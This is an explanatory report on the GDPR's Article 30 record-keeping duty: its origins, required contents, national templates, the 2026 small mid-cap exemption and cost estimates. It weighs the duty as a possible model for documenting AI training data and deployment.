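# GDPR Article 30 records of processing as a precedent for documenting AI training data and deployment

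## What is the GDPR's record-keeping duty, and why compare it with AI documentation?

Article 30 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires organisations to keep a written record of what they do with information about people. They must give this record to a regulator on request, but do not otherwise have to submit or publish it. The duty has applied since May 2018 to companies, public bodies and charities across the EU, most of which have little to do with technology.

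Lawmakers now want similar documents from the makers and users of artificial intelligence. Outsiders can seldom find out what data went into an AI model, where the data came from, or what a bank or hospital does with the finished system. For eight years, Article 30 has required organisations to write down the answers to such questions about personal data, so it offers a working example.

### The terms

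The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) for the draft GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Bank account numbers count, as do staff numbers that can be traced to one employee. The GDPR is under revision, but EU governments agreed in October 2026 to keep its current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Processing covers every operation on such data, from collecting and storing to sharing and erasing, so even a shop that only leaves old job applications on its server is processing them.

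The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. A furniture shop with forty employees is the controller of its payroll data. If the shop hires a payroll bureau to calculate wages, the bureau is a processor, because it handles the data on the shop's behalf. A data protection authority is the independent public regulator that enforces the rules in a country, such as the CNIL in France. Accountability is the principle that a controller must follow the rules and be able to show that it does. If the shop's policy is to delete job applications after six months, it needs to be able to show that it deletes them.

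A developer trains an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers using a large collection of examples, until the model can, for instance, continue a text sensibly. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific collection, such as past job applications and the recruiters' decisions on them. Deployment means using the trained model, for example to rank this month's applicants.

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds three terms. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority.

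Suppose the furniture shop buys a program that ranks job applicants. The company that trained the underlying language model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the company that sells the ranking program is the provider of an AI system, and the shop is the deployer. The shop is also the controller of the applicants' data. It knows who applied and why it wanted a ranking, but it has never seen the training data. The company that trained the model knows what data it used, but not who applied to the shop or why the shop wanted them ranked.

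### The duty in brief

Article 30 requires each controller to maintain a record of processing (also called a "ROPA" or "register"), a written inventory of its processing activities. The GDPR does not define a processing activity, but in practice it is a set of operations that serves a purpose, such as payroll. The inventory covers, among other things, the purpose, the kinds of people and data involved and the recipients, according to gdpr-info.eu's summary of the article. Processors must also keep a record. A firm that has no record, or cannot give the authority a complete one, risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its annual turnover. Some small firms are exempt, and the European Parliament voted in November 2026 to lighten the duty for firms with fewer than 1,000 staff, except where their processing carries high risks (Le Monde Informatique, *RGPD*, 2026). The record lets a firm demonstrate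 its compliance and lets the authority monitor the processing, according to Recital 82, one of the numbered paragraphs of reasons that precede the articles (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016).

### From public notification to an internal record

The GDPR's predecessor, Directive 95/46/EC, required controllers to notify the data protection authority before they began any automated processing (European Union, 1995, Articles 18 to 21). Each member state turned this requirement into national law. The notification gave the controller's name and address, the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients, any planned transfers outside the EU and a general description of security measures. Operations that posed specific risks had to be examined before they could start. The authority entered the notifications in a register that anyone could inspect, though the register could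 leave out the security description. Article 30 keeps much of that list of contents, and the larger change was in who holds the document and who may read it.

For the *Advice paper on notification* (2011), 25 national authorities described how the old notification system worked in their countries. These authorities sat in the Article 29 Working Party, the EU advisory body that produced the paper. Eight countries charged firms between €23.29 and €598.86 to notify, some once and others every year. At least one authority drew its whole budget from these fees.

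Fees were the smaller part of the burden for a firm that worked across borders. In the impact assessment, the European Commission imagined a chain with its head office in one country and franchised shops in 14 others. Five of the fifteen countries require no notification. Five charge €300 each, three charge €150 unless the shop has a data protection officer (someone who independently supervises compliance from within), one charges €500 and one €25, for a total of €2,475. The Commission also assumed four hours of a local lawyer's time at €250 an hour in each of the ten countries that require notification, which adds €10,000. Most of the expense in this example therefore went on finding out what each country required, and a single European form would have removed much of it. The Working Party recommended a common form with online submission.

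The usefulness of the notifications is harder to judge. Authorities used them mainly for inspections and audits, to find out whom to contact, and to inform the public. They found the purposes and categories of data most useful, while some found the security descriptions least useful. Six authorities found all of the information useful and four found none of it useful. Many kept no statistics on use of the public register, and those that did could not distinguish visits by citizens from visits by firms or their own staff. The Article 29 Working Party also observed that the entries were broad and rather vague, and that firms often forgot about the form after filling it in. It concluded that a public register was no longer the best way for people to learn what an organisation does with their data, and that the organisation should tell them directly.

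Recital 89 of the GDPR covers both complaints. According to the text in GDPR.eu's *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement*, notification produced administrative and financial burdens and "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". This is milder than calling notification useless, and the split among the authorities would not have supported a stronger claim. The lawmakers objected to a duty that applied indiscriminately, treating a corner shop's customer list like a hospital's patient files. They wanted procedures that focus on processing likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms.

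The regulators had wanted to keep notification for a list of risky kinds of processing, and they regarded an internal "inventory" as the first step towards accountability for everyone. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)11* (2012), the European Commission took up the inventory, proposing that controllers and processors document their operations "instead of a general notification" to the authority. Before high-risk processing starts, the GDPR requires the controller to analyse the risks in an impact assessment. If the controller cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the authority before going ahead.

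| | Notification under the 1995 directive | Record of processing under the GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owes it | Controllers | Controllers and processors |
| When | Before processing starts | For as long as processing goes on |
| Who holds it | The data protection authority | The organisation itself |
| Who may read it | Anyone, apart from the security description | The authority, on request |
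| Risky processing | Examination in advance | Impact assessment, and consultation if a high risk remains |

The internal record had a forerunner in the directive. Article 18(2) let member states exempt a controller from notification if it appointed a data protection official who worked independently and kept a register of its processing. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were among the countries with such officials, and the Working Party thought their experience had been good for compliance, though it gave no figures. The GDPR in effect made this exemption the general rule but dropped two of its safeguards. Many organisations now keep a record without any independent official, because a firm must appoint a data protection officer only if it monitors people systematically or handles sensitive data on a large scale, as Shahlaei and Berente (2024) explain in *An Analysis of European Data and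 AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations*. The directive also required an exempt controller, or a state-appointed body, to give the main contents of the register to anyone who asked, a right that Article 30 does not give the public.

The change had critics at the time. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the general duty to demonstrate compliance but listed the obligation to document all processing operations among the proposal's main negative elements (EDPS, 2012). The European Commission's *Safeguarding Privacy in a Connected World* (2012) promised that ending formalities such as notification would save €130 million a year, far less than the €2.3 billion it expected from replacing 27 laws with one. In a note from the negotiations, the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, recorded Belgium's view that the reform did not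 reduce the overall burden. The Commission disagreed, but Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and the United Kingdom were also unconvinced by its figures.

### Who the document is for

An organisation can keep its documentation internal and show it to a regulator on request, publish it, or give it to its customers. The choice affects what the organisation is willing to write and who can notice a mistake.

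A record of processing stays inside the firm, so the firm can name its suppliers and describe its systems without revealing anything to competitors. In principle, this lets it be frank and detailed. But nobody outside the firm will notice an error or a gap unless the authority asks to see the record, which it may never do.

Many more people can check a document if it is published. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which a novelist or a newspaper can read for signs that their own work was used. But competitors and opposing lawyers can read it too, so providers have a strong reason to keep it general.

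Documents for customers are the least visible of these, though customers may read them more carefully than anyone reads the others. Recital 81 of the GDPR calls for a contract between controller and processor that sets out, among other things, the purposes of the processing and the type of data. In AI, a company that builds a program for ranking job applicants needs to know what the underlying model can and cannot do. If the description is wrong, the company has a commercial reason to complain, though its complaint may never reach a regulator.

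The 1995 system tried to serve regulators and the public with nearly the same text. Regulators found it too vague for many of their purposes, and it is unclear how many citizens looked at it. Anyone who proposes an "Article 30 for AI" should therefore say whether it is meant for regulators or the public. A faithful copy of Article 30 would help an inspector but would not tell a novelist whether her books were in the training data.

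### What a good precedent would have to show

Supporters of a similar duty for AI would need to show four things about Article 30. The easiest to show is that firms can produce the record at all. An organisation with no lawyer on staff, like the furniture shop, has to be able to find the facts and write them down at a cost it can afford.

Firms also have to keep the records and keep them up to date. Under the old notification system, a firm could file a correct form and then let it go out of date. The best evidence of compliance is what authorities find when they ask for records at short notice. Surveys are weaker evidence because a firm that has broken the law may not admit it.

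The record then has to improve something. While writing it, a firm might discover that it holds data it has no use for, or an authority might finish an investigation sooner. There is some reason to expect the first benefit, because the Article 29 Working Party reported that filling in a notification made organisations examine their own processing. That benefit does not depend on sending the form to anyone. But a count of completed records cannot show whether they improve anything. The notification system lasted two decades, and authorities still could not agree on whether its contents were useful.

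Finally, the conditions that make the record work must also hold for AI. A controller chooses the purpose of its processing, so it should know that purpose before it begins. Processing such as payroll changes little from year to year. The firm and its contractors hold most of the facts, and an inspector can compare the record with the firm's systems. It is not clear that any of these conditions hold for a model whose developer trained it on billions of web pages for no single purpose and then sold access to thousands of other companies.

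Article 30 could thus work well for personal data and still be a poor guide to AI. A similar duty could also work for large AI developers even if small firms keep bad records under the GDPR, because the developers have far more staff and money.

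## What must an Article 30 record contain?

Many organisations keep their record of processing in a spreadsheet. One sheet gives the organisation's name and contact details, and the others describe each processing activity, such as payroll, customer orders or job applications. Article 30 specifies what each description must cover, but not in how much detail.

### The controller's fields

Article 30(1) lists what a controller's record must contain in seven points, (a) to (g). Harta, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory and financial burdens of EU legislation in four Member States*, compared how the authorities in Austria, France, Germany and Italy interpret each point. A German foundation for family businesses published the study. The list is the same in all four countries, but the authorities expect different amounts of detail.

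Point (a) requires the names and contact details of the controller, the data protection officer, any joint controller (an organisation that jointly decides why and how to process the data) and, if the controller is based outside the EU, its EU representative. The German authorities want a postal address, a telephone number and an email address so that they can reach the controller quickly.

Point (b) requires the controller to state the purposes of the processing. The German authorities want enough detail to make a preliminary assessment of whether the processing is lawful, but the examples in their guidance are as short as "payroll accounting" and "company car park management".

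Point (c) requires a description of the categories of people and of personal data. A shop, for example, writes "customers" and "delivery addresses", not the actual names and addresses. Germany's Federal Labour Court confirmed in December 2021 that a record need not list every item of data a firm processes. The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions, and the French and German authorities want a separate description of it.

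Point (d) covers recipients, again by category, so "banks" or "delivery companies" is enough. The German authorities recommend also listing internal departments that can see the data. The legal guide *Records of Processing Activities (Article 30 GDPR)* argues against this, because the GDPR's definition of a recipient covers only people and bodies outside the organisation.

Point (e) applies only if personal data go to a country outside the EU or to an international organisation, which the record must then name. The record usually need not explain how the data will be protected there. The exception is a last resort in Article 49, which lets a firm send data abroad for its own compelling interests if the transfer is not repetitive and concerns only a limited number of people. According to the official text on EUR-Lex (2016), the EU's database of law, the firm must then record its assessment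 and safeguards, which means giving reasons, while the rest of the record requires only description.

Only the last two points carry the words "where possible". Point (f) covers the time limits for erasing each category of data. A single category can contain documents with different legal retention periods, so a firm cannot always give one figure. The French and Italian authorities accept a criterion for deletion, such as the end of a lawsuit, in place of a fixed period. The German authorities do not accept a general reference to "legal retention periods".

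Point (g) is a general description of security measures. The French template offers a list to choose from, including backups and encryption, and the Italian authority accepts a summary. The German authorities, however, regard the description as usually mandatory, even though the wording is "where possible". If a firm encrypts its data, they want to know the method and the key length.

### The processor's record, its form and who may see it

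A processor's record under Article 30(2) is shorter than a controller's. A payroll bureau, for example, must record its own and each client's name and contact details, the kinds of processing it does for each client, any transfers outside the EU and, where possible, a general description of its security. It does not have to record purposes, categories of people and data, recipients or erasure periods, because those details belong in the client's record. The bureau is also the controller of its own employees' data, so it must keep a controller's record too.

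According to *Records of Processing Activities (Article 30 GDPR)*, it is widely accepted that a cloud company with many thousands of clients may list categories of clients rather than name each one, provided it can give the authority the full list on request. The German authorities also let subcontractors name only their direct client, not the companies further up the chain. An inspector tracing data through several contractors may therefore have to collect a record from each.

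Article 30(3) requires the record to be in writing, which includes electronic form. The record needs no signature, and the GDPR does not specify a language. A company in Austria can keep its record in English but must translate it into German before handing it to the authority.

Article 30(4) lets the data protection authority ask to see the record. If a German authority is investigating only one activity, such as video surveillance, the firm has to submit only the relevant part. The authority may also demand a printout of an electronic record, but only of the part it needs. The French authority notes that private firms may also choose to show their record to members of the public who ask.

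### What counts as one processing activity?

A controller has to fill in points (b) to (g) for every processing activity, so the length of the record depends on what counts as an activity. The GDPR defines "processing" but not "processing activity". Under that definition, saving a customer's address and printing it on a label would be separate operations, but nobody expects a shop to describe them separately.

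Harta and colleagues found no definition of "processing activity" in the guidance of the Austrian and Italian authorities. The French authority also gives no definition, but lists examples of a company's main activities, such as recruitment, payroll management, training and sales statistics. The German authorities describe a processing activity as a business process "at an appropriate level of abstraction", and add that each new purpose counts as a separate activity.

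The data protection authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg says the scope of each entry should depend on the size of the firm. A company with a few employees may treat all its personnel administration as one activity, from job applications to payroll. A medium-sized company should separate recruitment, the management of current staff and the termination of contracts. A large company may need dozens or hundreds of entries for its personnel department, with separate entries for applications from apprentices, working students and managers if it handles them differently.

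This is a sensible way to spare small firms, but it is hard to derive from the GDPR, which does not link the unit to a firm's size. It also fits poorly with the German rule that each new purpose is a separate activity, since hiring people and paying them are different purposes. Harta and colleagues wanted the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, to settle the required level of detail. When they finished their legal comparison in January 2023, the Board had issued no definition or template.

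The number of entries in a record is therefore a poor measure of how much a firm does with personal data. One firm could have five entries and another with identical practices could have fifty, even if both followed their authority's advice.

### What regulators' templates add

Small firms probably learn most of what they know about Article 30 from templates. In *A Common Semantic Model of the GDPR Register of Processing Activities*, Ryan, Pandit and Brennan (2021) compared templates from the regulators of Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom, chosen because they were available in English. The researchers split some of Article 30's seven points to get 12 required fields, and found all 12 in every template. The Danish, Finnish and Luxembourg templates did little more than copy the article, while the other three included more. After merging synonyms, the researchers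 counted 43 distinct concepts across the six templates, more than half of which go beyond Article 30.

*Towards a Semantic Model of the GDPR Register of Processing Activities* (Ryan, Pandit and Brennan, 2020), a longer version of the work, breaks down the fields in six templates by country. The Danish and Cypriot templates have 12 fields each, the British one 33 and the Belgian one 34. Four of the six have a field for the legal basis of the processing, and three have one for an impact assessment. Only the British template has fields for data breaches and automated decisions.

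The breakdown also suggests agreement on the 12 required fields is less complete than the 2021 paper implies. The Belgian and Luxembourg templates have no field for a joint controller or a foreign controller's representative. Few small firms have either, so the gap would seldom matter.

Harta and colleagues judged the French template the easiest to use of those they examined because, although it has many fields, firms can fill in most of them from drop-down menus. German firms must first read the guidance to learn what the authority wants, and Austrian firms get no official template. Most fields in the six templates that Ryan and colleagues compared had no suggested answers, so firms will describe the same processing in different words.

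### An example: a 12-person online shop

Suppose an online lamp shop in Bologna has 12 employees. A payroll bureau calculates the wages, a courier delivers the orders, and an American mailing company sends the newsletter. The record begins with the shop's name, postal address, telephone number and email address. Three of its entries might read as follows.

| | Payroll | Orders | Newsletter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
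| (b) Purpose | Paying staff and the contributions due on their wages | Selling and delivering lamps, handling returns | Telling subscribers about new products and offers |
| (c) People | Employees | Customers | Subscribers |
| (c) Data | Names, addresses, bank details, hours, wages, sick leave (health data) | Names, addresses, items bought, payment details | Email addresses, sign-up dates |
| (d) Recipients | Payroll bureau, bank, tax office, social security institution | Courier, payment company | Mailing company |
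| (e) Transfers outside the EU | None | None | United States |
| (f) Erasure | Ten years after the last entry in the accounts | Ten years after the last entry in the accounts | When the subscriber unsubscribes |
| (g) Security | Encrypted files that only the owner and the bookkeeper can open | Daily backups, a separate password for each employee | A separate password for each employee |

The ten-year period comes from the Italian Civil Code, which requires firms to keep accounting records for that long. With a few more entries, such as those for job applicants and suppliers, the whole record would fit on two or three pages.

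The shop's size does not exempt it at present, because payroll and web shops count as regular processing, as gdpr-info.eu explains. Le Monde Informatique reported that the European Parliament voted in November 2026 for a change to this rule. The change would free the shop from keeping the full record, since none of this processing looks high-risk.

The person who writes the record needs help from colleagues. The bookkeeper knows who receives the payroll data, and whoever runs the website knows what the order form collects. Larger organisations often have the data protection officer write the record. *Records of Processing Activities (Article 30 GDPR)* warns of a conflict here, because the officer also has to monitor compliance and would be checking their own work.

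An inspector reading these entries would learn that the subscribers' addresses go to the United States and could ask how the mailing company protects them. But the inspector could not tell whether the shop has 300 subscribers or 300,000, whether they agreed to receive the newsletter, or how the shop got their addresses.

### What the record leaves out

Article 30 does not require a controller to record where its data came from. If the lamp shop had bought its mailing list from a data broker instead of collecting addresses through its website, the newsletter entry could be the same apart from the sign-up dates. This omission may matter little for ordinary businesses, because most of their data come from their own customers and staff. It matters much more when Article 30 is used as a model for documenting AI training data, because the origin of the data is often the main thing that outsiders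 want to know.

Other articles of the GDPR require controllers to tell people where their data came from. Under Article 14(2)(f), a controller that obtained someone's data from a third party must tell that person the source and, if applicable, whether it was publicly accessible. Under Article 15(1)(g), a person who asks to see their data is entitled to any available information about its source, if they did not supply it themselves. A controller can meet these duties only if someone has noted the source, but the note need not be in the record of processing.

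Some authorities encourage firms to include the source of the data in the record anyway. The Belgian and British templates have a field for the original source, as Ryan and colleagues show. The German authorities consider it sensible and permissible to add the source if the firm also wants to use the record to demonstrate wider compliance. The French authority recommends adding everything the firm has to tell people about the processing, including the origin of the data. These are recommendations, so a firm that ignores them still has a complete record under Article 30.

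The seven points also omit the legal basis, which is the ground on which the GDPR permits the processing, such as the person's consent or the need to perform a contract. Many lawyers and authorities advise recording it, and the template from Baden-Württemberg has a field for it without indicating that it is optional. According to *Records of Processing Activities (Article 30 GDPR)*, the EU's Court of Justice held in May 2023 that a breach of Article 30 does not make the processing itself unlawful. Nor does a complete record show that the processing is lawful, since it need not state the legal basis.

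Article 30 does not require the record to state any quantities either. A corner shop and a national chain could both write "customers: names and addresses", although a leak at the chain would affect far more people.

Article 30 contains no rule on keeping old versions of the record. The Italian authority requires the date on which the firm created the record and the date of the last update, and the French template has fields for similar dates. In Germany, firms should document changes and keep that documentation for a year. The Austrian authority gives no instructions on updates, and Austrian legal commentary advises firms to delete activities from the record once they have ended, as Harta and colleagues report. A record that follows this advice describes what the firm does today but may be of little use to someone investigating what it did three years ago.

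### How the record differs from other documents, and how it helps

A privacy notice explains an organisation's processing to the people concerned, typically on its website. *How to draft a GDPR compliant retention policy*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that retention periods belong in both the notice and the record. The notice must also give the legal basis and explain people's rights, and customers must be able to understand it. The record can use the firm's internal terms and describe its security measures. A firm with a good record can use it to draft much of its notice.

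An impact assessment is more thorough than an Article 30 record and much rarer, since only high-risk processing needs one. If a firm installs cameras in a warehouse, it notes in the record that it films employees, why, and how long it keeps the footage. In the assessment, it must examine whether it needs the cameras at all, how they could harm employees, and how to reduce that harm. The German authorities recommend checking the record to find activities that need an assessment.

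Software writes a system log automatically, with one entry for each event, such as an employee opening a customer's order at 14:12 on a Tuesday. The Article 30 record would describe only the shop's processing of customers' orders and how it controls access to them. An inspector could use the log to check whether the shop restricts access as described in the record, but could not use the record to check the events in the log.

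The record helps the shop respond when someone asks for a copy of their data. If the person is both a customer and a subscriber, the entries show that the shop should search its orders and its mailing list, and that the courier and the mailing company have also received data. Listing categories of recipients satisfies Article 30, but it is usually not enough for the reply. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people are in principle entitled to know the specific recipients. The shop would have to name its courier, so it makes sense to keep the names next to the categories.

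Suppose a hacker copies the subscriber list from the mailing company. The mailing company must tell the shop without undue delay. If the shop has to report the breach, it must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Where possible, the report must describe the kinds of people and data affected and give the approximate numbers of people and data records. The shop can copy the kinds of people and data from its record, but not the numbers. The report must set out the likely consequences and what the shop is doing about them, which the shop has to work out for itself. The GDPR also requires controllers to document all their breaches, and the French authority recommends keeping that history in the record of processing as well.

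## Which small firms must keep records, and what does it cost them?

Article 30(5) of the GDPR exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records, but almost no working business can meet the exemption's conditions. The lamp shop in Bologna therefore has to keep a record, even though it has only 12 employees. EU lawmakers have agreed on easier conditions, which were not yet in force in early December 2026. Once they are, most firms of the shop's size will not have to record anything.

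### The original exemption

An organisation with fewer than 250 employees must record any processing that is likely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms, is not occasional, or includes sensitive data or data about criminal convictions. The first condition requires only "a risk", a much lower threshold than the high risk that makes an impact assessment necessary.

In practice, most cases depend on whether the processing is "occasional". In April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply, the Article 29 Working Party published a position paper on how to read the exemption. In its view, processing is occasional only if the firm does not do it regularly and it falls outside the normal course of business. The paper gives the example of staff data, which even a small organisation is likely to handle regularly and must therefore include in its record. The lamp shop pays its staff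 every month, so it must record its payroll processing. It would have to do so even if the processing were occasional, because the payroll data include sick leave, which is health data.

The Working Party was more lenient about how much a small firm has to record. It applied the conditions in Article 30(5) to each activity separately, although the article could also be read as requiring a firm with a monthly payroll to record everything else as well. Under the Working Party's reading, the lamp shop would have to record its payroll, orders and newsletter, but it could leave out a single prize draw for its tenth anniversary if it deleted the entries afterwards.

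This leaves the exemption covering very little. Even a sole trader with no payroll data to process usually has regular customers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) relies on the same reading, that firms with employees have to process those employees' data regularly and so are not exempt from keeping a record.

The Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR had a broader exemption, for firms with fewer than 250 employees that processed personal data only as an activity ancillary to their main business. A joinery that keeps data on its staff and a few dozen customers could have relied on it. The final law replaced the ancillary-activity test with the three conditions.

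### From 750 employees to 1,000

The reform grew out of a campaign on behalf of medium-sized companies that had little to do with data protection. The EU counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A firm that outgrows these limits often faces the same rules as a multinational. Business associations, including the Federation of German Industries, the French group METI and European Family Businesses, asked for a category in between. The French and German governments and the European Investment Bank wanted one too, as did Enrico Letta in a 2024 report on the single market. The Commission then discussed specific measures with industry representatives, and it mentions no consumer or privacy organisation in its account of these consultations.

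In May 2025, as part of a package called Omnibus IV, the Commission proposed to call the new category "small mid-caps" and to set its limits at three times those for small and medium-sized firms. According to the Council of the EU, these firms would have fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The proposal would raise the headcount limit for the Article 30 exemption from 250 to 750 and replace the three old conditions with one, so that a firm below the limit would need a record only for high-risk processing.

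Some governments wanted to raise the threshold further, and Agence Europe's *EU member states want to broaden definition of small mid caps* describes how they succeeded. The Council settled on 1,000 employees and €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, four times the limits for small and medium-sized firms. It seems to have had some doubts about setting an example, since the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Statement* (2025), written for the minutes, limits the new threshold to this package and adds that it is "not a precedent for any future legislation". A lawmaker who wants to use the same threshold in an AI law would therefore need to justify it separately.

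Negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed on the regulation on 3 June 2026. Parliament approved it on 24 November by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*. On 27 November the Council still had to adopt it formally, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The old conditions apply until the regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after its publication, which could not happen before mid-December.

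### What the new exemption covers

The agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) requires an enterprise or organisation with fewer than 1,000 employees to keep records only of specific processing activities that are likely to result in a high risk.

"High risk" has the same meaning as in Article 35, which covers impact assessments and gives three examples. The first is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them. The second is large-scale processing of sensitive data or data about criminal convictions, and the third is large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public. Other processing can also be high-risk, and each national authority publishes a list of the kinds that need an assessment.

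Almost every employer handles some health data, for example when staff take sick leave. Under Recital 10 of the new regulation, an employer does not have to keep a record of processing just because it needs sensitive data to comply with employment and social security law, unless it assesses the processing as likely to be high-risk. The lamp shop can therefore drop its payroll entry.

The negotiators added a second exception, for firms that must appoint a data protection officer. Such a firm has to record the core activity that makes the officer necessary, such as large-scale monitoring of people, whether or not it considers the activity high-risk. A private hospital with 600 employees needs an officer because of its patient files, so it must record what it does with them. It can leave out its payroll, which is ancillary to treating patients. A firm that appoints an officer voluntarily, or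 only because national law requires one, does not trigger the duty to keep a record by doing so.

The Commission's first draft, in 2012, would have used the distinction between core and ancillary activities to decide whether a small firm was exempt from keeping records. Fourteen years later, the distinction has returned in a narrower role, limiting what a firm must record if it is required to appoint a data protection officer.

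| Activity | Original rule | New rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll of a 12-person shop, with sick leave | Record: regular, and includes health data | No record, unless the shop assesses it as high-risk |
| The shop's newsletter | Record: regular | No record |
| The shop's one-off prize draw | No record | No record |
| A 40-person firm's program that automatically rejects job applicants | Record: regular | Record: high-risk |
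| Patient files of a private hospital with 600 employees | Record: the hospital is too large for the exemption | Record: core activity that requires an officer |
| The hospital's payroll | Record: the hospital is too large for the exemption | No record, unless the hospital assesses it as high-risk |

The exemption in the new Article 30(5) is not meant to cover public authorities. The article refers to "an enterprise or an organisation", which could include a small town hall, but Recital 8 excludes public authorities and bodies. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding as articles are. A municipality with 80 employees could therefore argue that it is exempt, though it would probably lose.

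The exemption in the new Article 30(5) depends only on a firm's number of employees, so a trading firm with 300 employees and a turnover of €5 billion qualifies. Solenn Paulic, in *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved*, describes the exemption as one for small mid-caps, which would mean that a firm must also meet the turnover or balance sheet limit. Those limits are part of the GDPR's new definition of small mid-caps, but Article 30(5) does not use that term, and the definition matters only for the articles on codes of conduct and certification.

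The same gap makes it unclear how a group of companies should count its staff. Unlike the definition of small mid-caps, Article 30(5) does not refer to detailed rules for calculating headcount and turnover. If each subsidiary counts separately, a group with 20,000 employees could consist largely of exempt companies. The GDPR's wording supports counting separately, because it defines an enterprise as a natural or legal person engaged in economic activity and uses a different term for a group. But exempting such companies would be odd for a measure meant to help smaller firms, and the authorities or the courts may not accept it.

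The reform has moved the Article 30 threshold from 250 employees to 1,000 and made the increase in record-keeping at the threshold much larger. Under the original rule, a firm that hires its 250th employee only has to add its occasional, low-risk processing to a record that already covers payroll, customers and suppliers. Under the new rule, a firm with 999 employees may have no record at all, and it will need a complete one when it hires one more person. The European Parliament's stated aim was to avoid a "cliff-edge", where a firm's obligations rise sharply as it grows (*Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*), which is a fair description of some of the laws in the package but a poor one of Article 30.

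### What the record costs

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save small and medium-sized firms about €66 million a year. The calculation has few steps.

| Step | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Small and medium-sized firms in the EU | 26 million |
| Those with at least one employee (38%) | About 10 million |
| Those without high-risk processing (90%) | About 9 million |
| Those that spend time on the record each year (half) | 4.5 million |
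| Time spent by each | 0.5 hours |
| Cost of an hour's work | €29.40 |
| Total saving per year | About €66 million |

The saving is €14.70 a year for each of the 4.5 million firms. The number of firms comes from an annual report on Europe's small and medium-sized firms, the share with employees from Eurostat (the EU's statistical office), and the hourly rate from a calculator that the Commission uses for its proposals. The other figures are guesses. The Commission admits that it has "no factual data supporting the assumption" that 90% of small firms would benefit and that half of them now spend half an hour a year on their records. It adds that the time depends on a firm's expertise and on whether it has a simple template, and probably varies by country.

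The guess about time matters most, because the total rises in proportion to it. Half an hour may be enough to change a line in a spreadsheet after the shop switches couriers, but it would not be enough to write the record in the first place. The Commission was mainly thinking of firms that already have a record. If each of the 4.5 million firms spent an eight-hour day on the record, the cost would be about €235 a firm and over €1 billion in total. If they paid a lawyer for the half hour, at the €250 an hour that the Commission assumed in 2012 for notifications, the cost would be €125 a firm and about €560 million in total. The €66 million figure is therefore a poor guide to the real cost, though it does show that the Commission thought the cost was small.

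Several omissions make the estimate too low. It leaves out sole traders without staff who regularly process customers' data, charities and other organisations that are not businesses, and new firms, which have to write a record from scratch. Other omissions make it too high. Firms that have never kept a record, or that decide to carry on keeping one, save no time when the duty ends. Firms that want to use the exemption also have to work out whether their processing is high-risk, and the Commission does not deduct that time. The Commission acknowledges that a record supports compliance with the rest of the GDPR, and so may save a firm some fines, compensation and damage to its reputation, but it puts no figure on these savings.

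The Commission estimated that 38,000 small mid-caps, firms with 250 to 749 employees, would each save half an hour a year at €29.40 an hour, or about €560,000 in total. It said it used the same method as for smaller firms, but it skipped the steps that removed firms with high-risk processing and halved the rest. With those steps, the total would be about €250,000. Either way, small mid-caps account for less than 1% of the reform's estimated savings. Nearly all the savings come from dropping the word "occasional", which the Commission could have done without raising the headcount limit.

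Half an hour is surely too little, however, for a firm with 700 employees, which may need dozens of entries for its personnel department alone. If each of the 38,000 firms spent 40 hours a year on its record, they would save about €45 million in total, not far below the Commission's figure for all small and medium-sized firms. The higher limit of 1,000 employees adds more firms, and these have the longest records. The business associations may therefore have had a stronger case than the Commission presented.

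The Commission first estimated that the whole package would save €400 million a year and has since lowered that to €380 million, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). On the Commission's figures, Article 30 accounts for about a sixth of the saving. Ending the old notification system was expected to save €130 million a year, about twice what the Commission now thinks small firms spend on the record that replaced it. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different firms and are more than a decade apart, but it does not support the idea that the record is a heavier burden than the forms it replaced.

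Within five years of the regulation's entry into force, the Commission must report on how the changes have worked, including their effect on administrative burden. To measure that effect, it would need to know how long firms spent on their records before the change, which will be harder to find out once they have stopped keeping them.

### Would an exempt firm save the work?

Harshvardhan Pandit, one of the researchers who compared the regulators' templates, argues that a firm has to gather the information for a record anyway to know whether it is exempt. The exemption depends on whether an activity is likely to result in a high risk, which under Article 35 depends on the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. To judge these, a firm has to know what data it holds, about whom, and what it does with them, which is much of what goes into a record. Under the accountability principle,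 a firm without a record will also have to explain its absence to the authority, and saying that nobody thought the processing was risky will not be enough.

The argument is strongest for a firm with many systems and departments. A logistics company with 900 employees may track its drivers, screen its applicants and film its warehouses. It has to list these activities before it can tell which are high-risk, and that list is the beginning of a record.

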